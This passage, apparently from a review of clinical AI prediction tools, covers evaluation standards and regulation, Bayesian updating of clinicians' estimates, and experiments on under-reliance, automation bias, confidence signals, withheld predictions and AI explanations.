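Public benchmarks are poor evidence of transfer partly because their questions and answers may be in a model's training data, so a high score can reflect some memorization. Splitting the benchmark randomly in half would not help, since the model may have seen both halves. Recent local records that have never been public avoid this problem, and they also contain the abbreviations and templates the model will encounter.

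### What reviewers and regulators ask for

PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, is a tool for judging studies of prediction models. It separates a study's risk of bias from its applicability, which is how well the study's patients, predictors and outcomes match the reviewer's question. A well-conducted study of women having surgery could therefore have a low risk of bias but raise serious concerns about its applicability to a general clinic. PROBAST+AI does not set a minimum level of performance or require that a model be tested where it will be used. Using the earlier version, PROBAST, Barreñada and colleagues rated 12 of 15 validations of ADNEX as having a high risk of bias, mainly because of small samples and the exclusion of patients with missing data.

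American rules have relied on disclosure. A federal rule from 2024 required companies that sell certified health record software to give users information about the predictive tools they supply, including any external validation and any results on local data. A company could comply by stating that such results were not available. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing these requirements.

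The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, goes further for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. Developers will have to use data that reflect the geographical and functional setting where the system is meant to work, as far as its purpose requires. Hospitals will have to monitor the system and tell the supplier if they find a risk. The Act does not require each hospital to measure calibration or net benefit on its own patients before using the system.

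## How clinicians revise their judgement after seeing a model's output

A hospital can test a tool on its own patients to find out whether the predicted risks are accurate and whether acting on them would do more good than harm. This does not show whether its clinicians will act on them. *Reliance* is how much a clinician's judgement or action changes because of a tool's output. Experiments have found clinicians ignoring good advice and following bad advice, sometimes in the same study.

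### How much an output should change a judgement

Bayes' rule, the rule for odds in the first section, gives a standard for how much to rely on a tool. The clinician multiplies the odds from their own estimate by the likelihood ratio of the tool's result. Suppose a doctor thinks a woman has a 30% chance of a bacterial urinary tract infection, or odds of 0.43. An AI tool detects such infections with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%.

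- A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. The odds rise to 0.86, a probability of 46%.
- A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.6 = 1/3. The odds fall to 0.14, a probability of 12.5%.

The negative result is the stronger evidence, because it changes the odds by a factor of three instead of two.

The calculation is correct only if the tool's result is new information. Suppose the tool's inputs include a dipstick test, a strip that changes colour when urine contains signs of infection. The doctor has also seen the dipstick, which is positive and has a likelihood ratio of 1.4 on its own. If the tool has made full use of the dipstick, the correct probability is still 46%. A doctor who counts the dipstick again gets odds of 0.86 × 1.4 = 1.2, a probability of 55%. With a treatment threshold of 50%, that doctor would prescribe antibiotics that the evidence does not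 justify.

Clinicians can make the same mistake when a model outputs a risk. ADNEX's 20% already accounts for the woman's age and scan, so a surgeon should not combine it with a separate estimate based on them. The surgeon should start from 20% and adjust only for facts the model lacked, such as a family history of ovarian cancer.

A doctor who follows Bayes' rule will still sometimes be misled. If the tool gives a false positive, the doctor is right to raise the estimated probability of infection from 30% to 46%, even though the woman has no infection. The number of times clinicians follow wrong advice is therefore not enough to show that they rely too much on the tool.

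### The Danish experiment

*AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) compared 372 Danish primary care physicians with this standard. The physicians came from about a fifth of the country's clinics. Each read six written cases of young women with urinary symptoms, estimated the probability of a bacterial infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics. They then saw a test result and answered both questions again.

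Huang and colleagues randomly assigned 193 physicians to receive a dipstick result and 179 to receive a result from a hypothetical AI tool that used the patient's medical records and the dipstick. They gave both tests a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%, and chose at random whether each result was positive or negative. The patients were invented and didn't need a true diagnosis, because Bayes' rule determines how far each result should move a physician's probability estimate.

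Physicians changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result, and by 7.6 points (41%) less after an AI result. Much of the difference came from physicians who largely ignored the AI. About 34% of physicians in the AI group changed their estimate by less than three points in at least four of the six cases, compared with 7% in the dipstick group.

Non-use on this scale would matter for any model with a small advantage. If a third of surgeons ignored ADNEX and gave every woman the advanced operation, gaining the equivalent of one extra true positive would take about 104 women instead of 69.

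The physicians who ignored the tool were similar to the others in age, sex, familiarity with generative AI and quality of antibiotic prescribing. They more often worked in clinics that relied on telephone consultations and used microscopes less. In written comments, they tended to say they distrusted the tool or could not see how it worked. Physicians who used the tool were more likely to mention its accuracy or the additional data behind it. Nobody mentioned legal liability, possibly because malpractice suits are rare in Denmark.

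Some of the 41% gap may be reasonable. A dipstick measures something new, while the AI tool's prediction came partly from facts that physicians had just read, such as the patient's other diseases and medicines. Evidence that overlaps with what physicians used for their first estimate deserves less weight. But the cases contained few such facts, and the tool also used the dipstick result, so overlap is a poor reason to ignore the prediction altogether.

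Physicians also misjudged how much more a negative result should count than a positive one. The table shows the factor by which physicians changed the odds, calculated from Huang and colleagues' regression results.

| | Positive result multiplied the odds by | Negative result divided the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Dipstick, all physicians | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| AI tool, all physicians | 1.8 | 1.8 |
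| AI tool, without those who ignored it | 2.4 | 2.3 |

Doctors revised the odds by close to the correct factors after a dipstick result, but they treated positive and negative results from the AI tool as equally strong evidence. A doctor who started at 30% and divided the odds by 1.8 after a negative result would end at about 19% instead of the correct 12.5%. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to training. Doctors learn that a negative dipstick of this kind helps to rule out infection, but they have no such training with a new AI tool, and giving them its sensitivity and specificity did not make up for that.

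In three further cases, every physician saw an AI result and a dipstick result, which always agreed. About half of the physicians learned that the AI tool had already used the dipstick result, and saw a reminder on every screen. The others learned that it had not, so the two results were separate evidence. Both groups changed their estimates by about 21 points, but under Bayes' rule the change would have been 7.3 points smaller where the evidence overlapped. Fewer than 30% of physicians thought they could interpret a dipstick better than the tool, and excluding them from the analysis did not change the result.

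These errors mostly led to more antibiotics. Physicians prescribed them in 14% of cases after a negative dipstick and about 18% after a negative AI result, although chance could explain that difference (p = 0.09). The evidence is clearer for cases where physicians had already planned to prescribe. They changed about 40% of these decisions after a negative dipstick and 25% after a negative AI result. After positive results, prescribing did not differ significantly between the two tests.

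Counting the dipstick result twice had a larger relative effect. In cases with the same mild symptoms, physicians prescribed antibiotics 8% of the time after a positive AI result alone and about 16% of the time when they also saw the positive dipstick result that the tool had already used. This comparison is based on only 130 decisions by 80 physicians.

Because the patients were invented, nobody can tell which of these prescriptions were wrong. The physicians also encountered the tool only once, and experience might change how they use it. There is some evidence that their answers reflect real habits, because physicians who prescribed more in the experiment worked in clinics that prescribe more for comparable patients.

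Agarwal and colleagues (2023) had earlier found double counting in an experiment that showed radiologists an AI model's probabilities. According to Huang and colleagues, a central finding was that the radiologists treated the model's output as if it were independent of their own evidence. Overlap is hard to avoid in radiology, because the model and the radiologist examine the same image. Agarwal and colleagues also found that intermediate probabilities could make decisions worse, so Huang and colleagues gave their physicians a simple positive or negative result.

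### Following wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong output over one's own correct judgement or other evidence. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three cases. About 70% of both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

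| | Sound advice | Flawed advice in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors affected only the other three, the loss in those cases was about twice as large, at 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the top diagnosis.

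The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so the difference between the groups combines two effects. Flawed advice may have led physicians away from diagnoses they would have reached alone, which is automation bias. These physicians also lacked the help that the other group received. A physician who would have missed the diagnosis alone would add to the difference without having been misled.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which eight pathologists read lung tissue slides from 658 real cases. Each pathologist read every case with and without an AI model's prediction, with a four-week break between the two readings. Accuracy was 83.2% without the prediction and 91.7% with it.

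The model was wrong in 15 of the 658 cases, which accounted for 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). The final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of those 120 readings (78%). In 81 of the 93, the same pathologist was also wrong without the model, and in only 12 was the pathologist right without it, so the 78% overstates automation bias.

Only a small share of all readings, 12, changed from right to wrong with the model. But this harm was possible only where the pathologists were right without the model, which was the case in at most 39 of the 120 readings, so at least 31% of those right diagnoses became wrong. The total harm was small mainly because the model was seldom wrong, as Guo and colleagues also conclude. Another 477 readings were wrong without the model and right with it.

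In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of cancerous cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with a model's estimates in view. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

The experts' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. But laboratories need at least 25% tumour cells for one kind of DNA sequencing, and the model did not clearly help experts judge whether samples met that threshold. Experts moved from the wrong side of the threshold to the right side in agreement with the model in 29 assessments, and from the right side to the wrong side in 38. That difference could be chance, but the results show how estimates can improve on average without leading to better decisions.

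Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 by all 560 assisted assessments and report an automation bias rate of 7%. The rate would be higher if they divided only by the assessments in which an expert had been right and the model was wrong.

They also used a regression to estimate how much weight the experts gave the model. The final estimate was roughly 0.55 times the expert's first estimate plus 0.44 times the model's. Nearly equal weights are reasonable if expert and model are about equally accurate and make independent errors. The experts gave the model less weight when it was wrong, but still moved towards it. When they had only ten seconds per image, the weights were 0.50 for their first estimate and 0.48 for the model's. Time pressure did not make harmful changes more frequent, but the average error in those assessments was 28 points with the time limit and 19 without it.

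### Correct advice that changes few minds

Dermatologists in a German study relied on advice far less. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) showed 223 dermatologists 24 sets of skin lesion images. The dermatologists rated each lesion on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant, saw the AI's rating and could then change their own. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate. It was wrong in five of the 24 cases, which Küper and colleagues had chosen at random.

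| First answer and advice | Cases | Answers changed to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, correct advice | 1,384 | 139 (10%) became right |
| Right answer, wrong advice | 569 | 82 (14%) became wrong |

The dermatologists rarely corrected a wrong answer after seeing correct advice from the AI, and they were slightly more likely to abandon a right answer after seeing wrong advice. Their accuracy still rose by about one percentage point, from 63%, because the advice was correct much more often than it was wrong. They would have been right 79% of the time if they had copied the AI's answers.

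Bayes' rule can explain some of this reluctance. Advice that is right in 19 of 24 cases has a likelihood ratio of about 19 / 5 = 3.8, if it is equally accurate for benign and malignant lesions. A dermatologist who gives a lesion a 20% chance of being malignant should move only to about 49% after the AI classifies it as malignant. One who starts at 30% should move to 62%. Küper and colleagues counted a malignant lesion as correctly classified only if the rating was above 60, so a dermatologist who was confident that a lesion was benign could revise the rating perfectly and still be counted as wrong. But on average the dermatologists moved only about a tenth of the way from their own rating to the AI's, much less than in these examples.

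Physicians in an American trial also gained little from a capable model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases using their usual resources, either with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians working without it. This suggests that physicians rejected or overlooked good advice, though they may also have asked the model less useful questions than the researchers did.

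### Learning from patients' outcomes

Clinicians might correct both kinds of error if they could see how their patients fared. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, using an invented disease and drug. Physicians saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time, each with an AI label of high or low sensitivity to the drug. They decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups, so the labels were uninformative.

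In the first experiment, 105 physicians assessed an effective drug, and 70% of treated patients recovered compared with 20% of untreated patients. In the second, 118 physicians assessed an ineffective drug, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled lowly sensitive | Correct rating |
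|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Effective drug: rating | 70 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rating | 68 | 47 | 0 |

The physicians acted on the labels and still believed them after 60 patients. Their own decisions probably helped sustain the belief. They treated fewer patients in the group labelled as having low sensitivity, so they saw fewer recoveries on the drug in that group. Physicians who treated more of these patients rated the drug higher for them. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in members of the public.

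In the first experiment, physicians could reasonably keep some belief in the labels. An average physician treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. With so few patients, chance could easily hide a true difference of 20 points in recovery. Nobody had told the physicians that the AI might be wrong, and they had no medical knowledge of the disease to weigh against it.

The physicians' error in the second experiment is harder to excuse, because they rated the drug as moderately effective even though treated and untreated patients recovered equally often. However, even without AI, people commonly overrate useless treatments when most patients recover anyway, and the experiment had no group without labels to show how much the AI added to the error.

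Feedback may help more when clinicians know the disease and use a tool that works. Huang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues in which radiologists received feedback over time while reading lung scans with AI. The radiologists became more productive and rejected the AI's information less often, though they did not stop rejecting it.

### How clinicians can rely too little and too much

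The findings of under-reliance and automation bias are compatible because they concern different sets of cases. Studies usually find under-reliance across all cases together, where clinicians would do better if they gave the advice more weight, and they find automation bias in the cases where the advice is wrong. Clinicians who cannot tell good advice from bad will show both under-reliance and automation bias.

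Suppose that a doctor working alone judges 700 of 1,000 patients correctly, that an AI advisor judges 900 correctly, and that their errors are independent. The advisor is right and the doctor wrong for 270 patients, and the reverse is true for 70. If the doctor accepts the advice in 40% of disagreements, regardless of who is right, the doctor corrects 108 errors, makes 28 new ones, and ends up judging 780 patients correctly.

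A researcher who studied only the 70 patients would report that wrong advice overturned 40% of the doctor's correct judgements, whereas one who studied all 1,000 would report that the doctor made 120 fewer correct judgements than the advisor. Urging the doctor to be more sceptical would reduce the 28 new errors but also the 108 corrections. The doctor would gain most from recognising which advice is wrong, but the dermatologists were only slightly able to do this.

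Averages can also hide differences between clinicians. A third of the Danish physicians ignored the AI tool, while the rest gave its positive results slightly more weight than they deserved. Telling all of them to trust it more would help the first group but could make the others overreact further.

### Why the studies differ

The size of each problem varies greatly between studies. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that produced one of the largest estimates of automation bias. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

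| Study | Participants and material | When the advice came | How often it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 372 primary care physicians, written cases | After a first estimate | No true diagnosis |
| Flawed ChatGPT advice | 44 physicians, written cases | On request | 3 of 6 cases in one group |
| Goh and colleagues | 50 physicians, written cases | On request | Not set by the researchers |
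| Vinas and colleagues | 223 physicians, invented patients | Before each decision | Labels had no value |
| Küper and colleagues | 223 dermatologists, lesion images | Straight after a first rating | 5 of 24 cases |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts, real tissue images | Two weeks after a first estimate | Substantial errors on about half |
| Guo and colleagues | 8 pathologists, real patients' slides | With the slide | 15 of 658 cases |
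| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists, mammograms | With the image | 12 of 40, after 10 correct |

The image studies used material much closer to practice than the written cases did, but no answer in any of these experiments affected a patient's care. The written cases also leave out much of what might make a doctor doubt the advice, such as the patient's appearance or a remark that does not fit the diagnosis.

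The timing of the advice may explain some of the variation. Wrong suggestions had the largest effect on the radiologists, who saw them together with the image. The dermatologists had to give their own answers first and then hardly changed them. Rosbach and colleagues' experts also judged first, but two weeks before they saw the model's estimate, and they gave it almost as much weight as their own. People may defend an answer they have just given more than one they no longer remember. However, none of these studies randomised whether the advice came before or after the clinician's own judgement, and they also differ in task and in the quality of the advice. Estimating a percentage of cells by eye is difficult, so a pathologist has good reason to accept help. Language models can now also give advice while a doctor is still forming an opinion. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot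 in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested suggestions that arrived during the conversation with the patient and also found a sign of overreliance.

Advice, whether good or bad, tends to affect less experienced clinicians more. In Guo and colleagues' trial, accuracy rose by 12.5 points among junior pathologists and 4.4 among senior ones. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a language model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the gain. Experience also reduced reliance among the dermatologists and Rosbach and colleagues' experts, but it does not reliably protect against bad advice. The most experienced radiologists still lost 37 points when the suggestion was wrong.

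How often a model is wrong affects both how much harm a given tendency to follow wrong advice will do and how much trust the advice deserves. In the Pakistani trial, physicians who had used ChatGPT before had no reason to expect serious errors in half of its answers. Their trust was too high for the trial but might have been about right for the unaltered model. But clinicians get little practice in noticing errors when a tool is rarely wrong. A pathologist who read 100 cases with Guo and colleagues' model would see about two wrong predictions, too few to learn which kinds of case the model gets wrong.

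## Whether showing confidence or withholding doubtful predictions improves reliance

Software could help clinicians avoid following wrong advice by showing its confidence in each answer, withholding the answers most likely to be wrong, or giving reasons clinicians can check.

### The argument for showing confidence

The argument has four steps, and each makes a claim that researchers can test:

1. The model is less confident when it is wrong. Researchers can compare its confidence with its accuracy. Language models often fail this test, as an earlier section described.
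2. The display conveys that confidence. Researchers can ask clinicians what they take a number or colour to mean.
3. Clinicians notice it. Researchers can ask them afterwards what they saw.
4. Clinicians then rely less on doubtful answers without relying less on good ones. Showing this takes an experiment with both right and wrong advice.

Clinicians can easily miss a change in a tool's reliability. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* describes an experiment in which an AI tool became less reliable as 48 participants used it. Only 12.5% reported the decline unprompted, and 37.5% did when asked whether the system had changed. Average trust still fell, from 3.40 to 3.03, so some participants may have reacted to the errors without recognising the pattern.

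An invented example shows how much a confidence signal could achieve. In the previous section, a doctor judged 700 of 1,000 patients correctly alone, and an advisor judged 900 correctly. The doctor reached 780 correct judgments by accepting the advice in 40% of disagreements. Suppose the advisor now reports low confidence for 150 patients, including 60 of its 100 errors, and that these warnings are unrelated to whether the doctor's own judgment is right. The advisor is correct for 60% of these 150 patients, which is worse than the doctor's 70%, and for about 95% of the others.

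| How the doctor handles disagreements | Patients judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Accepts 40% of all advice | 780 |
| Ignores low-confidence advice, accepts 40% of the rest | 786 |
| Ignores low-confidence advice, accepts 80% of the rest | 872 |
| Ignores low-confidence advice, accepts all of the rest | 915 |

Ignoring the doubtful answers adds only six correct judgements, because the doctor and the advisor disagree about 69 of the 150 patients and the doctor was already rejecting most of that advice. The larger gain comes from accepting confident answers more often, so a signal that only makes clinicians more sceptical would achieve little here.

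### Experiments with confidence scores

Confidence scores can improve decisions if they are accurate. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, had 184 people solve logic puzzles with advice from an AI system. Well-calibrated confidence scores improved participants' accuracy by 20% (95% confidence interval 18% to 23%), while miscalibrated scores improved it by 2% (0% to 4%). People tended to accept advice given with high confidence even when it was wrong. When miscalibrated scores were low, people rejected correct advice.

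The participants were not clinicians, and a logic puzzle contains all the information needed to check an answer, which a patient's notes rarely do. Calibration alone is not enough to produce such a gain, because a tool that shows its average accuracy beside every answer is calibrated but does not help users tell good answers from bad ones.

Participants also rated the system as more useful when its confidence was high, so a hospital that chose a display by asking staff which they preferred could end up with an overconfident one.

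Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial of confidence signals for physicians, registered as NCT07328815. The trial builds on the design of the Pakistani trial of flawed ChatGPT advice. Fifty physicians, all with at least ten hours of training in language models, are to diagnose six written cases with advice that ChatGPT produced in advance. The researchers put deliberate errors into the advice for three cases.

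One group sees the advice as plain text. The other also sees ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured signal for each case. To set the colour, three language models rate their confidence in the advice, and the researchers take the average:

- red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy
- orange if it is higher than that but below 100%
- green if it is 100%

Both groups receive the same flawed advice, so a difference between them would show the effect of the display. The same physicians see both the colours and the accuracy figure, so the design cannot separate the two effects.

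Advice shown in red can still be more likely right than wrong. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85%, advice with 80% confidence would appear in red, although four in five such recommendations would be right if the confidence is calibrated. Physicians who rejected everything in red might make more errors than before. To detect this, the researchers would need to report the three cases with sound advice separately from the three with flawed advice.

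### Probabilities and uncertainty ranges

*Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes a planned trial at the University of California, San Francisco, on how clinicians should combine a model's output with their own estimates. In the trial, 100 clinicians will read eight written cases of chest pain or breathlessness and estimate the probability of five diagnoses from the history alone. They will then see a simulated AI output and revise their estimates.

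In the trial, clinicians see either an ordinary predicted probability or one the software has updated by Bayes' rule, using likelihood ratios. Each kind appears with or without a 95% confidence interval. Half of each clinician's cases come with misleading predictions, so the trial can test whether either format helps clinicians recover from bad advice.

A confidence interval may give a clinician no reason to change a decision. By the formula in the first section, the expected gain from treatment rises linearly with the patient's risk. A patient whose true risk is equally likely to be 5% or 19% therefore has the same expected gain as a patient whose risk is known to be 12%. With a threshold of 10%, the clinician should treat both.

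A wide uncertainty interval is a reason to seek more information, such as another test, before deciding. If no more information is available, withholding treatment because the interval is wide is a mistake. Experiments on uncertainty intervals should therefore record what clinicians do as well as how sure they feel.

### Withholding doubtful predictions

A tool can hide a doubtful prediction instead of marking it. Computer scientists call this *selective prediction*. Estimates of its value usually assume that clinicians who see no prediction will decide as they would have without the tool. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine American states.

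The clinicians read cases based on real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, a common condition that doctors often misdiagnose. For each patient, they rated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) as causes, and chose treatments. A patient could have any combination of the three. An AI model gave a score for each cause.

The model made 135 predictions for 45 patients, from which Jabbour and colleagues picked out 28 with an average accuracy of 10%. Each clinician judged three cases alone and then six with the model. The study randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the predictions and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of those 28. The second group first had to confirm that they understood the message to mean only that the model offered no prediction.

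The table shows how clinicians judged the conditions for which the model was mostly wrong.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Missed diagnoses, among patients with the condition | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False alarms, among patients without it | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |

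Hiding the wrong predictions restored most of the lost diagnostic accuracy, but clinicians made different errors than they had without AI. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, a relative increase of 18% that could be due to chance. Missed treatments rose by 35% in relative terms, which was statistically significant.

For every 100 patients with a condition and 100 without it, clinicians missed 7 more diagnoses and raised 6 fewer false alarms when the tool withheld its predictions than when they had no tool. This was a worse result overall if a miss is even slightly worse than a false alarm.

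However, every clinician judged the cases without AI first, so practice or fatigue may explain part of this difference. The comparison between the two groups with AI is more reliable because it was randomised. Hiding wrong predictions reduced false alarms from 43% to 21%, but missed diagnoses were about equally common in both groups.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest several reasons why clinicians might miss diagnoses when the model withholds a prediction. Clinicians may take the missing prediction as a sign that the condition is absent, despite the instructions. The scores still on the screen may also draw their attention to the other conditions. Clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the model withheld a prediction, and this may have changed how they reasoned.

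For the other 107 predictions, which were 91% accurate, diagnostic accuracy rose from 80% without AI to 85% in the group that saw all predictions and 86% in the group that had the bad ones hidden. Weighted by the size of the two sets, overall accuracy was about 77% without AI, 79% with all predictions shown and 81% with the bad ones hidden. Reporting only accuracy would have favored hiding predictions and left out the missed treatments.

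These results probably overstate how well a tool can select which predictions to hide, because the researchers already knew which ones were wrong. A real system has to estimate this, so it will hide some correct predictions and show some wrong ones.

### When hiding predictions helps

Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, studied two prediction tasks using emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and a Boston hospital. In one, a model predicted at triage which patients would die or need intensive care. In the other, it predicted at discharge which patients would return within 30 days. A second model, the auditor, hid predictions that seemed likely to be wrong or uncertain.

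Brown and colleagues took the original decisions from the records and simulated how clinicians would respond to the model, without involving real clinicians. The simulated clinicians changed a decision only if the model predicted a worse outcome than they had expected. They always accepted such a prediction for patients who were elderly, had many illnesses or medicines, or had a severe complaint, and 20% of the time for other patients.

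The table gives the AUROC for each strategy. Where the auditors differed, it shows the best of the three that Brown and colleagues tried.

| | Model alone | Clinicians alone | Clinicians shown everything | Clinicians with predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
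| Discharge, Boston | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

Hiding some of the model's predictions removed useful advice at triage, where the model was better than the clinicians. At discharge, where the clinicians were better, it prevented most of the harm the model would have caused, but clinicians in Boston would still have done slightly better without the model.

Overall performance is only a rough guide to whether hiding predictions will help. In the invented example, the advisor was much better than the doctor overall but worse on the 150 patients for whom it reported low confidence, so ignoring those predictions helped. A hospital needs to know whether the doctor is more accurate than the advisor on the patients whose predictions the advisor would hide.

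The simulation also assumes that clinicians who see no prediction keep their original decision. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment suggests that this is wrong, and that real clinicians might miss more sick patients than simulated ones. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how users interpret a missing alert. They see simulation as a way to choose which designs are worth testing in a trial.

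### Explanations

If clinicians could check a model's reasoning, they might not need a confidence score. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang et al., 2025) tested this with 257 medical students in China. Each student answered 15 exam questions about which of five drugs to prescribe, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. The advice was right 73% of the time, while the students scored 62% on similar questions without it. Half the students also saw an explanation of the advice.

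Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. Because the advice was usually right, the average effect was a gain of 3.3 points:

0.734 × 6.3 − 0.266 × 4.9 = 4.6 − 1.3 = 3.3

Explanations therefore prevented about 3.5 times as many errors as they caused. They would do more harm than good only if the errors they caused were more than 3.5 times as serious as the ones they prevented, and exam scores do not measure how serious an error is.

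Khanna and colleagues attribute the harm to language models writing equally convincing explanations for right and wrong answers. Students who saw explanations changed their answers as if the advice were 88% accurate when it was right and 79% accurate when it was wrong. Explanations also made students more certain of their answers when the advice was wrong. More able students who were appropriately unsure lost the most, 12.4 points, when wrong advice came with an explanation.

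Showing probabilities did not stop explanations from doing harm when the advice was wrong. Some students saw a single recommendation, and others saw the top two drugs with a probability for each, such as 70% and 30%. When the advice was wrong, adding an explanation lowered performance by 3.1 points with a single recommendation and 6.6 with probabilities. These figures measure only the effect of adding an explanation, so they do not show that probabilities are harmful without one.

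Khanna and colleagues calculate that showing explanations only when the AI is very confident would achieve 70% of the possible benefit, compared with 52% for always showing them. They did not test the selective policy. Students might treat a missing explanation as a signal, as Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians may have done with a missing prediction.

Clinicians may be harder to mislead than the public. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports a study in which primary care physicians and members of the public diagnosed skin conditions from images. When the AI was wrong, the public's accuracy fell by 14.6% if they saw only its answer and by 21.1% if they also saw an explanation. Physicians resisted explanations that conflicted with their own judgement. Overall, physicians' accuracy improved by 25.8% with the answer alone and by 17.7%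 with an explanation, but the difference between the two could be due to chance. Explanations made physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right.

The format of an explanation may also matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups of 23 to 30. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The other three groups saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, its list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

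| | Diagnosis alone | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working without AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Radiologists' agreement with wrong diagnoses | 25% to 31% | 63% to 80% | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was too large to attribute to chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps radiologists recognise errors. The last row partly supports this: radiologists who saw the reasoning agreed with wrong advice less often than those who saw the list, but no less often than those who saw only a diagnosis. Some radiologists might also have made the same errors without the advice.

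Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers, so the groups did not receive the same advice. Step-by-step reasoning still did better after a statistical adjustment for these differences. But it had no significant effect in the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. That result doesn't settle the question, because this subset leaves out many of the cases in which AI made the most difference. To isolate the effect of the explanation, researchers would have to give every group the same diagnoses.

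### What clinicians say they want

LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, surveyed 136 American clinicians about AI that prescribes drugs without a clinician reviewing each prescription. About 67% of respondents said they would not permit AI prescribing without *confidence-based escalation*, a safeguard in which the AI stops and passes the case to a clinician when its confidence falls below a set level.

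Respondents cared whether the system's confidence was accurate. They gave an average safety rating of 3.7 to a system with calibrated confidence and 2.1 to one with uncalibrated confidence, on a five-point scale comparing each system with one that never escalates. They considered an unreliable safeguard worse than none. Escalation did not persuade them to accept AI prescribing in general, and support for letting AI issue new prescriptions without a clinician's approval was 5% or less.

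Respondents wanted to see different things after an escalation, depending on why the AI was unsure. If the evidence did not clearly favour one treatment, 71% wanted a summary of the competing options and 15% wanted no recommendation. If the AI had seen too few similar patients, 37% wanted the summary and 47% wanted no recommendation.

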